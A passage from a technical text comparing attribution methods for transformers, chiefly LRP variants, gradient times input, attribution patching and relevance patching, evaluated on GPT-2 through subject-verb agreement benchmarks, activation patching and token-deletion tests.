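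Full coverage of GPT-2 means only that every operation has a rule. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on RoBERTa, Flan-T5 and two vision models, but not on GPT-2. Their suggested rule for additions is also a concern for GPT-2, because it splits relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the addends. If an entry of the residual stream is 3, a sublayer adds −1, and the sum has a relevance of 2, the basic LRP rule gives 3 to the stream and −1 to the sublayer. The absolute rule gives them 1.5 and 0.5, so a sublayer that lowered the output gets positive relevance, as in the counterexample by Bach and colleagues.

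autoLRP, a package released in 2026, also works on PyTorch's operations and has ready-made settings for CP-LRP and AttnLRP. It reports an error when an operation has no rule, which is safer than silently using the ordinary gradient.

### Different methods under one name

A result labelled "LRP" is hard to interpret without knowing which rules the code applied. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations for transformers, including the one by Ali and colleagues, used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and omitted the activation rule in the MLPs. They credit Eberle and colleagues with the first implementation for a complete transformer, in 2023. The missing rule may explain part of the small gaps between output and total relevance that Ali and colleagues attributed to biases.

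In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) use LRP to improve attribution patching. They list the AH rule among the standard rules for transformers but didn't use it in their experiments. On GPT-2, they froze the divisors and gates but left the attention gradient unchanged, so their "LRP" is not CP-LRP.

| Method | Normalization | GELU | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | ordinary gradient | ordinary gradient | ordinary gradient |
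| LRP in Ali and colleagues | divisor frozen, at least in attention blocks | no LRP rule | weights frozen |
| LRP in Arras and colleagues (CP-LRP) | divisor frozen | gate frozen | weights frozen |
| AttnLRP | divisor frozen | gate frozen | half rule, ordinary softmax gradient |
| LRP in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, on GPT-2 | divisor frozen | gate frozen | ordinary gradient |

DynamicLRP's settings changed between experiments, so it doesn't fit in one row. Lee and Millan Arias used the AttnLRP rules for Flan-T5 but not for RoBERTa, and for the vision transformer they skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does. They also used a variant of the linear rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

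These differences limit what a comparison can establish. If CP-LRP beats gradient times input on GPT-2, any of its three repairs could be responsible. An advantage for the LRP of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues can come only from how it treats the divisors and the gates, so it can't show whether freezing the attention weights helps.

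## Test against annotated evidence in GPT-2

On GPT-2, CP-LRP's highest scores fall on the verb's subject far more often than those of gradient times input. Arras and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences, all resembling "The keys to the cabinet", with one to four attractors between the subject and the verb. Attractors are nouns of the opposite number to the subject, such as the singular "cabinet" after the plural "keys".

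For GPT-2 the procedure was as follows:

1. Cut the sentence off just before the verb, because GPT-2 sees only the text to the left of the word it predicts.
2. Find the verb's subject with a dependency parser, a program that identifies grammatical relations. The subject's tokens count as the correct answer.
3. Discard the sentence if the parser finds no ordinary subject, or if GPT-2's vocabulary splits either form of the verb into several tokens. This left 28,602 sentences. Half of them have at most eight tokens, and in 85 percent the subject is a single token.
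4. Let GPT-2 choose between the singular and the plural verb, and explain the logit of the form it prefers minus the logit of the other.
5. Keep only the correct choices (91.9 percent for the smallest GPT-2, 94.1 percent for GPT-2 XL) and compare the token scores with the subject.

### Four metrics

The invented scores from the beginning show how the metrics work. They were 0.1 for "The", 2.4 for "keys", 0.0 for "to", 0.1 for "the" and −0.6 for "cabinet".

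- The top-two rate (a version of the "pointing game") is the share of sentences in which a subject token has one of the two highest scores. This sentence counts as a success.
- The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-scoring subject token, averaged over sentences. Here it is 1, and it would be 0.5 if "keys" came second.
- The relevance mass is the subject's share of all positive relevance, here 2.4 out of 2.6, or 0.92.
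- Per-token accuracy is the share of tokens whose score has the expected sign, which is positive for the subject and zero or negative for everything else. Here it is 3 out of 5, because "The" and "the" have slightly positive scores.

The table gives the smallest GPT-2 first in each cell and GPT-2 XL second.

| Method | Top-two rate | Reciprocal rank | Relevance mass | Per-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
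| Gradient times input | 0.262 / 0.321 | 0.353 / 0.408 | 0.152 / 0.198 | 0.565 / 0.608 |
| Random scores | 0.277 / 0.277 | 0.360 / 0.360 | 0.151 / 0.151 | 0.501 / 0.501 |
| Gradient norm | 0.592 / 0.579 | 0.551 / 0.546 | 0.255 / 0.265 | 0.153 / 0.153 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 / 0.779 | 0.634 / 0.658 | 0.318 / 0.351 | 0.408 / 0.384 |
| CP-LRP | 0.738 / 0.823 | 0.706 / 0.754 | 0.367 / 0.407 | 0.445 / 0.392 |
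| ALTI-Logit | 0.867 / 0.885 | 0.808 / 0.852 | 0.342 / 0.402 | 0.330 / 0.320 |

Gradient times input finds the subject no more often than random scores do on the smallest GPT-2, and only slightly more often on GPT-2 XL. CP-LRP ranks the subject in the top two in about three quarters of the sentences on the small model and four fifths on GPT-2 XL. With some 26,000 sentences, the sampling error of a top-two rate is only about 0.003, which is too small to explain even the gap between CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

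AttnLRP differs from CP-LRP only in attention, where it keeps the ordinary softmax gradient instead of freezing the attention weights. AttnLRP raises the top-two rate from 0.262 to 0.705, and CP-LRP raises it by only another 0.033, so most of the gain probably comes from the normalizations and the MLPs. Ali and colleagues likewise found that the AH rule contributed little once the LN rule was in place.

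### ALTI-Logit and the earlier GPT-2 test

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, the method with the best ranking, in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. Like CP-LRP, it freezes the divisors and the attention weights. Each attention layer's output at the last position then splits into one term per attended position. The dot product of each term with $U_{\text{are}} - U_{\text{is}}$ is that position's contribution to the logit difference.

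But after a few layers, the vector at "cabinet" also contains information from "keys", so a position's contribution can't all be credited to the token there. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates the proportion of each vector that comes from each input token, and divides the credit in those proportions. In the paper's example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to a prediction. The word "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives $10\times\tfrac12 + 4\times\tfrac14 = 6$ logits.

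ALTI-Logit is cruder than LRP in two respects. Its proportions measure how much a token contributes to a vector as a whole, whether or not that contribution concerns the verb's number. It also doesn't distribute the last-position MLPs' contributions to the logit among the tokens, so the token scores alone don't add up to $f$. ALTI-Logit still ranks the subject higher than CP-LRP does on both models, though CP-LRP puts a slightly larger share of its positive relevance on the subject.

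Ferrando and colleagues had already compared several methods on GPT-2 with sentences from the same source, measuring only the reciprocal rank. On the smallest model, ALTI-Logit scored between 0.57 and 0.64 depending on the number of attractors, and gradient times input scored between 0.22 and 0.36. Random scores gave 0.25 to 0.33.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because many of the labels were wrong. Arras and colleagues found that the earlier benchmark took the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even if it belonged to another verb. In "The guard says the keys to the cabinet", it would have marked "guard" as correct instead of "keys". With the new labels, ALTI-Logit's reciprocal rank on the smallest GPT-2 is 0.81 instead of about 0.60. Gradient times input stayed at the level of random scores, as one would expect if its ranking had little to do with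 the subject under either set of labels.

### Why the gradient alone does better

The gradient norm scores a token by the size of its gradient vector, ignoring the signs and the token's own vector. Arras and colleagues tried two norms and reported the better result. On the smallest GPT-2, the gradient norm finds the subject in 59.2 percent of cases, more than twice as often as gradient times input. The gradient evidently contains information about the subject, and multiplying by the input loses it.

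Layer normalization probably explains this. It removes the output's sensitivity to the vector's length, which is all that gradient times input measures, while the gradient norm still reflects sensitivity to the vector's direction. By the formula for the input scores, gradient times input can even be negative for "keys" in the complete model, and "keys" then drops toward the bottom of the ranking.

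Results from the repeated-name sentences, where the correct answer is the name that occurs once, fit this account. On the smallest GPT-2, Ferrando and colleagues report a reciprocal rank of 0.860 for the gradient norm but only 0.111 for gradient times input. Random scores achieved 0.245. If gradient times input were merely noisy, its result would be close to random, so it must have ranked the correct name low with some consistency. GPT-2 XL shows the same pattern, with 0.829 for the gradient norm and 0.131 for gradient times input. Judging from these ranks, the correct name's score is usually negative.

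The norm isn't a reliable substitute, though. Since it has no sign, it can't distinguish a word that pushes the model toward "are" from one that pushes it toward "is". On Llama-3.2-1B its top-two rate was 0.283, not far above the 0.241 for random scores. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, found the opposite order in preliminary experiments with their own models, with the norm doing much worse than gradient times input.

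### CP-LRP or AttnLRP?

AttnLRP's extra route through the queries and keys should have been an advantage, but on GPT-2 it ranks the subject lower than CP-LRP does. In the other two model families that Arras and colleagues tested, AttnLRP is ahead:

| Model | CP-LRP, top-two rate | AttnLRP, top-two rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 |
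| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 |

Arras and colleagues say that they can't yet explain the reversal, since the architectures consist mostly of similar components. Llama's MLPs multiply two activations, and the two LRP variants have different rules for products, so part of AttnLRP's lead there may come from the MLPs rather than from attention. But AttnLRP also wins on BERT, whose MLPs contain no such product. On GPT-2, AttnLRP may do worse because it tends to favour the last token, which in these sentences is often an attractor. But it should have the same tendency on Llama, where it does no visible harm.

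Special tokens are another possible explanation. Llama's input begins with a start-of-text token, while GPT-2's inputs in this benchmark have none (the shortest has two tokens, only enough for a subject and an attractor). If the start token acts as an attention sink, a method with frozen attention weights can pass a lot of relevance to it. In Arras and colleagues' Llama-3.2-1B heatmaps, ALTI-Logit gives the start token high relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues saw CP-LRP do the same in LLaMA 2.

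The metrics provide slight evidence of this. Given a reciprocal rank of 0.533 and a top-two rate of 0.690, CP-LRP can have ranked the subject first in at most 38 percent of the Llama-3.2-1B sentences. By the same reasoning, it ranked the subject first in at least half of the sentences on the smallest GPT-2. Something in Llama's input often outranked the subject, and the start token is the most obvious candidate. BERT also has special tokens, but its figures show no clear sign that they outranked the subject, so this explanation may apply only to Llama. It would be easy to test on GPT-2 by adding a start token to every sentence and checking whether CP-LRP falls behind AttnLRP.

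The advantage of either variant may also depend on the task. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used both to diagnose failures of large language models on realistic benchmarks. The two performed comparably, and both were substantially better than the plain gradient.

### Why per-token accuracy misleads

Per-token accuracy reverses the order of the table. Gradient times input comes first on both GPT-2 models, and every other method does worse than random scores. (The text of the paper names the plain gradient as the winner, but the paper's own table gives it the lowest value of all, 0.153.)

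Most tokens are not part of the subject, so a method can get most signs right without identifying it. In "The keys to the cabinet", a method that scored every token zero would get four of the five signs right. The gradient norm is positive everywhere, so it is right only on the subject's tokens, and its 0.153 is the average share of tokens that belong to the subject. A method that always returned zero would therefore reach 0.847 on GPT-2, higher than every method in the table. Gradient times input could also get its 0.565 without identifying the subject, by assigning signs at random and making about 41 percent of them positive.

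LRP is at a disadvantage here because its scores have to add up to the explained logit difference, apart from what biases and the softmax absorb, and that difference is always positive. Small positive scores for words like "The" then count as errors. Some of these scores may be correct, since the determiner in "These keys", for example, is as plural as the noun. Arras and colleagues also conclude that the assumption behind the metric is inadequate.

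### Is the subject what GPT-2 uses?

The other metrics avoid this defect, but they too assume that GPT-2 uses the evidence a grammarian would choose. A program that used the parser to find the subject, then scored it 1 and every other token 0, would get perfect results on all of these metrics without using GPT-2. Ding and Koehn call this agreement with human intuition "plausibility" and distinguish it from faithfulness.

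The objection is serious, but the attractors weaken it considerably. These nouns between the subject and the verb all have the opposite number from the subject, so a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would usually choose the wrong verb. A preference for plural verbs doesn't explain GPT-2's success either. About 67 percent of the sentences need a plural verb, so a model that always chose the plural would be right that often, while the smallest GPT-2 is right 91.9 percent of the time. Even if all its mistakes were on singular sentences, it would still get about three quarters of those right, despite the plural attractors. In most of the correct cases, then, information about the subject's number must reach the verb from somewhere, most obviously from the subject itself.

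The choice of $f$ also helps. In Ding and Koehn's example, "At the polling station people", the phrase "polling station" is a good reason to predict "vote" but has nothing to do with the verb's number. To deal with this, they replaced the model's final layer with one trained to predict only singular or plural. The logit difference has a similar effect, since "polling station" presumably raises the logits of "vote" and "votes" by similar amounts, so most of its effect cancels.

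There is also some evidence from inside GPT-2. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes attention heads that attend strongly from the verb's position to the subject, but presents this analysis as insight into what the heads do, not as conclusive. In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) showed that an LSTM, an older type of network, handles agreement more accurately when it better distinguishes subjects from other nouns. But Hao measured that ability with LRP, so the result can't count as independent support for LRP.

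Words other than the subject noun can also indicate the verb's number. The GPT-2 circuit study also found heads that attend to "and" in compound subjects. In "Alice and Bob", both names are singular and the conjunction makes the subject plural, so a faithful method could well rank "and" above "Alice". Ferrando and colleagues similarly left out two sets of test sentences because quantifiers such as "many" indicated the number in addition to the noun. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that parser mistakes add further noise.

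One result gives a reason not to treat the labels as the truth about the model. In short template sentences such as "The grandfathers of Diana drink", Ferrando and colleagues also removed each token in turn and ranked the tokens by how much the smallest GPT-2's output changed. Measured against the labels, this ranking had a reciprocal rank of 0.557, compared with 0.949 for ALTI-Logit and 0.488 for random scores. Deletion is an imperfect test because it produces unusual text such as "The of Diana", but the gap shows that a method can match the grammatical labels more closely than the behaviour it is supposed to explain does.

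Including the model's mistakes would make the test harder to pass by grammar alone. Ding and Koehn included them when they tested their own 16-layer transformer. When the model chose the right verb form, a noun of the same number as the correct verb had to score highest. When it chose the wrong one, an attractor had to score highest. On natural newspaper sentences, gradient times input passed in 55.1 percent of the correct cases, hardly more than the 54.6 percent for random scores. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, passed in 85.1 percent. It also passed in 73.7 percent of the cases where the model was wrong, which a method that always favoured the true subject could not do. The smallest GPT-2 gets about 2,300 of the benchmark's sentences wrong, and it would be useful to know whether CP-LRP scores the attractor highest on those.

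Imperfect labels are unlikely to explain the difference in the table between 0.262 for gradient times input and 0.738 for CP-LRP, because GPT-2 must be getting the grammatical number from somewhere near the subject. They could explain the difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP if, in a few thousand sentences, GPT-2 also relied on a determiner, a conjunction or an attractor, and AttnLRP correctly assigned relevance to those words.

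Attribution methods can be tested by intervention without grammatical labels. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tests AttnLRP and a version of gradient times input this way on the smallest GPT-2. It uses repeated-name sentences for GPT-2 and tests subject–verb agreement only on Llama, so it isn't a replication.

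## Test by intervening on GPT-2's activations

An experimenter can test attribution scores without deciding which word ought to matter, by changing an activation inside GPT-2 and checking whether the scores predicted the change in output. The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from another prompt.

Take the repeated-name prompt "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the book to", and a second prompt with the names swapped throughout, "After Tom and Anna had lunch, Anna gave the book to". Let $f$ be the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom", and suppose that it is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. An experimenter can measure the effect of the first block's MLP at the second "Tom" as follows:

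1. Run GPT-2 on the second prompt and save the MLP's output at the same position, where the token is now "Anna".
2. Run GPT-2 on the first prompt, but overwrite the MLP's output at the second "Tom" with the saved vector.
3. Let all the later layers compute as usual, and read off $f$.

If $f$ falls from 3 to 1, the effect is −2, but this depends on the second prompt. For example, a head that makes names in general more likely does so equally on both prompts, so patching it doesn't change $f$, even if GPT-2 couldn't complete the sentence without it.

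Activation patching is also slow, because every activation needs its own run. With 12 tokens, 12 blocks and three kinds of activation, a single pair of prompts takes 432 runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an activation is $n$ on the first prompt and $n'$ on the second, and $g$ is the gradient of $f$ at $n$, the estimate is

$$(n' - n)\cdot g = n'\cdot g - n\cdot g.$$

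The last term, $n\cdot g$, is gradient times input. If $n'$ is a vector of zeros, the estimate is the negative of the gradient-times-input score. Attribution patching is therefore gradient times input with the input replaced by the difference between activations on two prompts. Both methods share the gradient's errors, but they multiply the gradient by different vectors, so evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

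### What normalization does to a patch

The different multiplier matters most at layer normalization, where the gradient is orthogonal to the input, so the terms of gradient times input cancel and $n\cdot g$ is zero. Attribution patching avoids this exact cancellation because $n'\cdot g$ can take any value.

Attribution patching can still predict a change with the wrong sign. In the earlier example, a normalization layer had input (1, 2, 6) and its third output was 1.389. Changing the input to (6, 2, 1) lowers that output to −0.926, a change of −2.315. Attribution patching multiplies the input difference (5, 0, −5) by the gradient (0.044, −0.055, 0.011) and predicts +0.165. Freezing the divisor gives exactly the right prediction, −2.315, because both inputs happen to have the same divisor and the layer is linear when the divisor is fixed.

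The gradient fails here because it describes only the first small step toward (6, 2, 1). A straight line between two vectors of equal length passes through shorter vectors, so that step shrinks the divisor and raises the output slightly.

The size of this error has a simple formula. Suppose that an experimenter patches the whole vector before the final normalization, and that the centred vectors on the two prompts have the same length and form an angle $\theta$. Leaving aside the learned shift, the ordinary gradient differs from the frozen one by $f\tilde x/\lVert\tilde x\rVert^2$, where $\tilde x$ is the centred vector on the first prompt. If $\Delta f$ is the true change, then

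$$(x'-x)\cdot g = \Delta f + f\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

In the example the vectors point in nearly opposite directions ($\cos\theta=-0.786$), so the error is $1.389\times1.786 = 2.480$. Two prompts that differ only in their names probably give much more similar vectors, and attribution patching can then be fairly accurate even where normalization causes a large error in gradient times input. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.9, $f$ is 3 and the true change is −6, attribution patching predicts −5.7, an error of 5 percent. Gradient times input at the same place sums to 0 instead of 3, whatever the angle.

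### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the difference $n'-n$ but replace the gradient with the one from LRP's modified backward pass. They call this relevance patching (RelP), and it takes no more compute than attribution patching.

They generated 100 pairs of repeated-name prompts from three templates and compared both methods' estimates with the results of activation patching for the residual stream, the attention layer outputs and the MLP outputs. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

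| Model | Activation | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Small | Attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Small | MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Residual stream | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Attention outputs | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Medium | MLP outputs | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | Residual stream | 0.740 | 0.853 |
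| GPT-2 Large | Attention outputs | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| GPT-2 Large | MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had essentially no linear relationship with the true effects, while RelP's matched them closely. RelP's gains were generally smaller on attention outputs, because attribution patching already did well there in the two smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Small, RelP was slightly worse there. RelP had the higher correlation on every kind of activation in the other five models, which were two sizes of Pythia, two of Qwen2, and Gemma2-2B. It was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62.

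A single bad estimate can produce a correlation this low, even if the others are accurate. Suppose four MLPs have true effects of −4, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a method gets the last three exactly right but estimates the first as 0.5. The correlation is then −0.42. Something like this may have happened in GPT-2, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues observe that attribution patching is particularly unreliable at the first block's MLP. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method whose estimates were all exactly ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1.

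RelP kept the ordinary attention gradient on GPT-2, so these results support only the two repairs that CP-LRP and AttnLRP share, the frozen divisors and GELU gates. They can't show whether the AH rule works better than AttnLRP's half rule.

In GPT-2 Large, the correlation for attention outputs rises from 0.461 to 0.965 without any change to the softmax gradient, so most of the error in those estimates must have come from the normalizations and MLPs that the attention outputs pass through later. Patching an attention output also leaves the attention weights in its own layer unchanged. Patching queries or keys, where Kramár and colleagues found many large errors, would be a harder test of the softmax gradient.

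Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied RelP to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars". They used the scores to select a circuit, a small set of components meant to account for the behaviour. They then replaced the activations of all components outside the circuit with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps, which needs several times as much computation. This experiment doesn't include attribution patching as a baseline, so it provides less evidence about the value of the LRP rules than the GPT-2 results do.

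### GPT-2 without layer normalization

If the gradient's main problem is the normalization divisor, attribution patching should work much better in a GPT-2 without one. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes such models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL. The researchers replaced the divisors with constants, one group of normalizations at a time, and continued training so that the rest of the network could adjust, using 0.3 to 1 percent of the original amount of training data. The resulting models have a slightly higher loss (the average negative log probability of the correct token) than copies that received the same extra training with normalization intact: 2.88 versus 2.81 for GPT-2 Small, and 2.40 versus 2.38 for GPT-2 XL.

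With a constant divisor, the LN rule and the ordinary gradient are the same, so attribution patching on the altered GPT-2 Small amounts to RelP with only the LN rule, on a slightly different model. The researchers compared it with activation patching on repeated-name prompts, in the residual stream before each block. To their surprise, attribution patching was no more accurate than in the original model. They concluded that other nonlinearities, such as the softmax and the MLPs, must be the main limitation.

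This result can be reconciled with RelP, which raised the correlation for GPT-2 Small's residual stream from 0.753 to 0.968. Besides addressing the divisor, RelP froze the GELU gates, while the GPT-2 without normalization still has GELU's ordinary gradient. Since RelP did so well with the softmax gradient unchanged, the softmax is unlikely to be the main obstacle in the residual stream. The most likely source of the error is therefore the MLPs, either alone or in combination with the normalizations.

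A combination is quite possible, because an error in one layer can hide an improvement in another. If a gradient has the wrong sign after passing back through a GELU, a correct divisor further back only rescales it and leaves the sign wrong. Freezing the divisor might then help little by itself but a great deal once the GELU gate is frozen too.

The comparison also calls for caution because the two versions of GPT-2 have different weights, and the extra training may have made some other part of the network less linear. It did have side effects. In the original models, the vector at the first position becomes much longer than the others in the middle layers, but this doesn't happen in the models without normalization. Attention sinks also became somewhat less common, with the rate in GPT-2 Medium falling from about 55 to about 45 percent. The comparison covered only the residual stream, whereas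 RelP's largest gains were on MLP outputs.

The claim that normalization is the main problem still holds for gradient times input, because the cancellation follows from the algebra and a result about attribution patching can't refute it. The small error in the formula above also suggests why removing normalization might not help attribution patching. But the attribution patching result is evidence against the broader claim that normalization makes GPT-2's gradients poor predictors of interventions.

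Two experiments would settle most of the question. The first is to run RelP on the original GPT-2 with only the divisors frozen, then with only the gates frozen. The second is to run gradient times input on the verb sentences in a GPT-2 without normalization. If the divisor is why gradient times input fails on those sentences, the subject's top-two rate should rise well above 0.262.

The altered models also show how inaccurate a frozen divisor can be. For each attention head in the original GPT-2 Small, the researchers calculated the head's direct contribution to the logits with the divisor frozen, then compared it with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalizing again. The average error was about 50 percent. In the model without normalization, the two numbers are identical. This agrees with the earlier finding that the LN rule poorly predicts the effect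 of removing one small component just before the final normalization. RelP's high correlations are for a different intervention, replacing an activation with another plausible one, which may change the vector's length much less.

### A second-order correction

Instead of changing the gradient's rules, one can keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the approximation. This is the approach of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the corrected estimate is

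$$g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the output. It describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. GPT-2 is too large for anyone to write out $H$ in full, but the product $H\delta$ takes only one additional backward pass. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path from $n$ to $n'$ into several steps and apply the correction at each.

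A single GELU neuron shows what this buys. Suppose that a patch moves its input from −1 to 2, which raises its output by 2.113:

| Estimate | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.250 |
| Frozen gate, as in RelP | 0.476 |
| Second-order, one step | 0.839 |
| Second-order, two steps | 2.142 |

Freezing the gate corrects the estimate's sign but not its size. The second-order estimate also has the correct sign, and with two steps it is nearly exact.

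Zhang and Wang tested the correction on individual attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using repeated-name prompts and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a later year. They took the five heads with the largest true effects on the log probability of the correct token and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

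| Method | Error on repeated names | Error on years |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 18.07% | 44.06% |
| Second-order, one step | 12.00% | 33.80% |
| Second-order, five steps | 2.97% | 23.33% |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 3.30% | 32.98% |
| GIM | 54.71% | 41.35% |

The advantage over integrated gradients is statistically clear for the names but not for the years. By Zhang and Wang's count, the five-step version takes ten backward passes per head and prompt, compared with one for attribution patching. To save computation, they correct only the heads where the second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate. On the repeated-name prompts, this gave 97 percent of the benefit of the one-step correction with 28 percent of the computation.

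Even one badly estimated head can matter to someone trying to identify a mechanism. One head in GPT-2's fifth block has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates its effect at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Across a broader set of prompts, the median error of attribution patching in GPT-2 Small was 5.1 percent for attention heads, 32.8 percent for the inputs to MLP neurons and 42.1 percent for the residual stream. One correction step reduced these errors to 1.3, 12.1 and 14.2 percent. Similarly, in RelP's results, attribution patching in GPT-2 Small was accurate for attention outputs but much less accurate for the residual stream.

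Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response downstream, rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They found almost no correlation between a neuron's own curvature and the curvature of the whole network's response, and correcting only for the neuron's curvature made the estimates much worse. But one of their results fits this poorly. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 percent when they patched MLP neurons before the activation function and 4.3 percent when they patched them after it. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so the neuron's own GELU must account for most of the difference. This supports the suspicion that GELU is a major source of error, one that RelP repairs but the GPT-2 without normalization does not.

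No one has compared this correction directly with RelP. Zhang and Wang mention RelP but leave it out of their main comparison because of its "different granularity". RelP's published results are for whole attention and MLP layers, while theirs are mostly for individual heads. A comparison is still possible because RelP's backward pass also yields a score for every head. Zhang and Wang's error measure would be a stricter test than correlation, because it penalizes estimates of the wrong size. The neuron example suggests that the multi-step correction may well be more accurate by that measure, but RelP needs only one backward pass.

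### GIM and the effect of combining repairs

During the backward pass, GIM freezes the divisors, halves the gradient at products of activations and flattens the softmax. In *GIM* (2025), Edin, Csordás and colleagues tested the method on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. None is GPT-2, but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B are similar in size to GPT-2 XL.

For internal activations, they replaced the vectors in one layer with that layer's average, starting with those each method scored highest, and measured how far the output fell. On Llama-3.2-1B, GIM was clearly better than attribution patching and integrated gradients in the early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late layers. The other models showed similar patterns. The early layers are also where attribution patching performs worst in GPT-2, at least for the MLP outputs.

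They also scored input tokens and replaced them with spaces. Comprehensiveness is the average relative fall in the output when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced first, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same measure when the lowest-scoring tokens are replaced first, so lower is better. The table shows the results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

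| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.59 |
| CP-LRP | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.63 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 0.23 |
| GIM | 0.62 / 0.26 | 0.51 / 0.31 |

AttnLRP and GIM perform much better than gradient times input on both models, but CP-LRP performs worse than gradient times input on Qwen. Edin and colleagues say their version of CP-LRP freezes only the divisors and the attention weights, which leaves the products in these models' MLPs without a rule. GPT-2's MLPs have no such products, so CP-LRP's poor result on Qwen is weak evidence about GPT-2.

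The ablations are more informative about the normalization puzzle. Edin and colleagues started from gradient times input and added GIM's modifications separately and together. They report that the modifications are much more effective in combination, especially the frozen divisor with the halved gradient, which together improved both measures substantially on every model. This is evidence for the kind of interaction that could reconcile the RelP results with those from the GPT-2 without normalization, although GIM's halved gradient applies to products rather than to GELU.

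Flattening the softmax further improved the scores on most models but sometimes worsened them on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the other models. Edin and colleagues couldn't establish that the large gradients were the reason. They also couldn't show that the softmax change helps by counteracting self-repair, because it alters the backward pass in other ways too.

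They don't compare GIM with RelP. The only results for GIM on GPT-2 here are Zhang and Wang's, and they are mostly bad. On repeated names, GIM had three times the error of attribution patching and recovered 74.8 percent of the true top five heads, compared with 87.6 percent for attribution patching. This is partly because GIM is designed to estimate the joint effect of several changes, while activation patching changes one component at a time. Zhang and Wang's results for GIM also conflict with each other. On Pythia-410M, GIM increased the error for attention heads from 22.3 to 34.1 percent with repeated names, but reduced it from 4.4 to 2.6 percent in a separate comparison on 20 prompts. They describe their implementation only as a change to the softmax's backward pass. If it left out the frozen divisor and the halved gradient, it lacked the two modifications that accounted for most of the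 improvement in the original ablations.

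## Test by deleting input tokens

If "keys" matters to GPT-2's choice of verb, removing "keys" from the sentence should change the output. Deletion tests apply this check to a whole ranking of tokens, as Edin, Csordás and colleagues did by replacing tokens with spaces. The tests need no grammatical labels and work with any method that assigns scores to tokens.

### Deletion curves for five tokens

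Take the invented scores again: 0.1 for "The", 2.4 for "keys", 0.0 for "to", 0.1 for "the" and −0.6 for "cabinet", with $f = 2$. Delete the tokens one at a time, starting with the highest score, and record $f$ after each deletion. Then go back to the full sentence and delete the lowest scores first. If each deletion lowers $f$ by exactly the token's score, which is unrealistic but simple, the results are:

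| Tokens deleted | $f$, highest score first | $f$, lowest score first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −0.4 (without "keys") | 2.6 (without "cabinet") |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 2.4 (only "keys" left) |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Over the five deletions, $f$ averages −0.42 when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted first and 2.02 when the lowest-scoring are deleted first. The difference of 2.44 measures the area between the curves, and larger is better. With random scores, both averages would be 0.8 in the long run, so the area would be zero. A method that ranked the tokens in exactly the reverse order would get −2.44.

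An insertion curve starts from an empty sentence and restores the highest-scoring tokens first. If both tests use the same filler for missing tokens, this produces the same partial sentences as deleting the lowest-scoring tokens first, but in reverse order, so it adds no independent evidence.

Only the order of the scores affects these curves. If "keys" had a score of 0.2 instead of 2.4, it would still come first and the curves would be identical.

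### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out deletes a single token and then puts it back before deleting the next:

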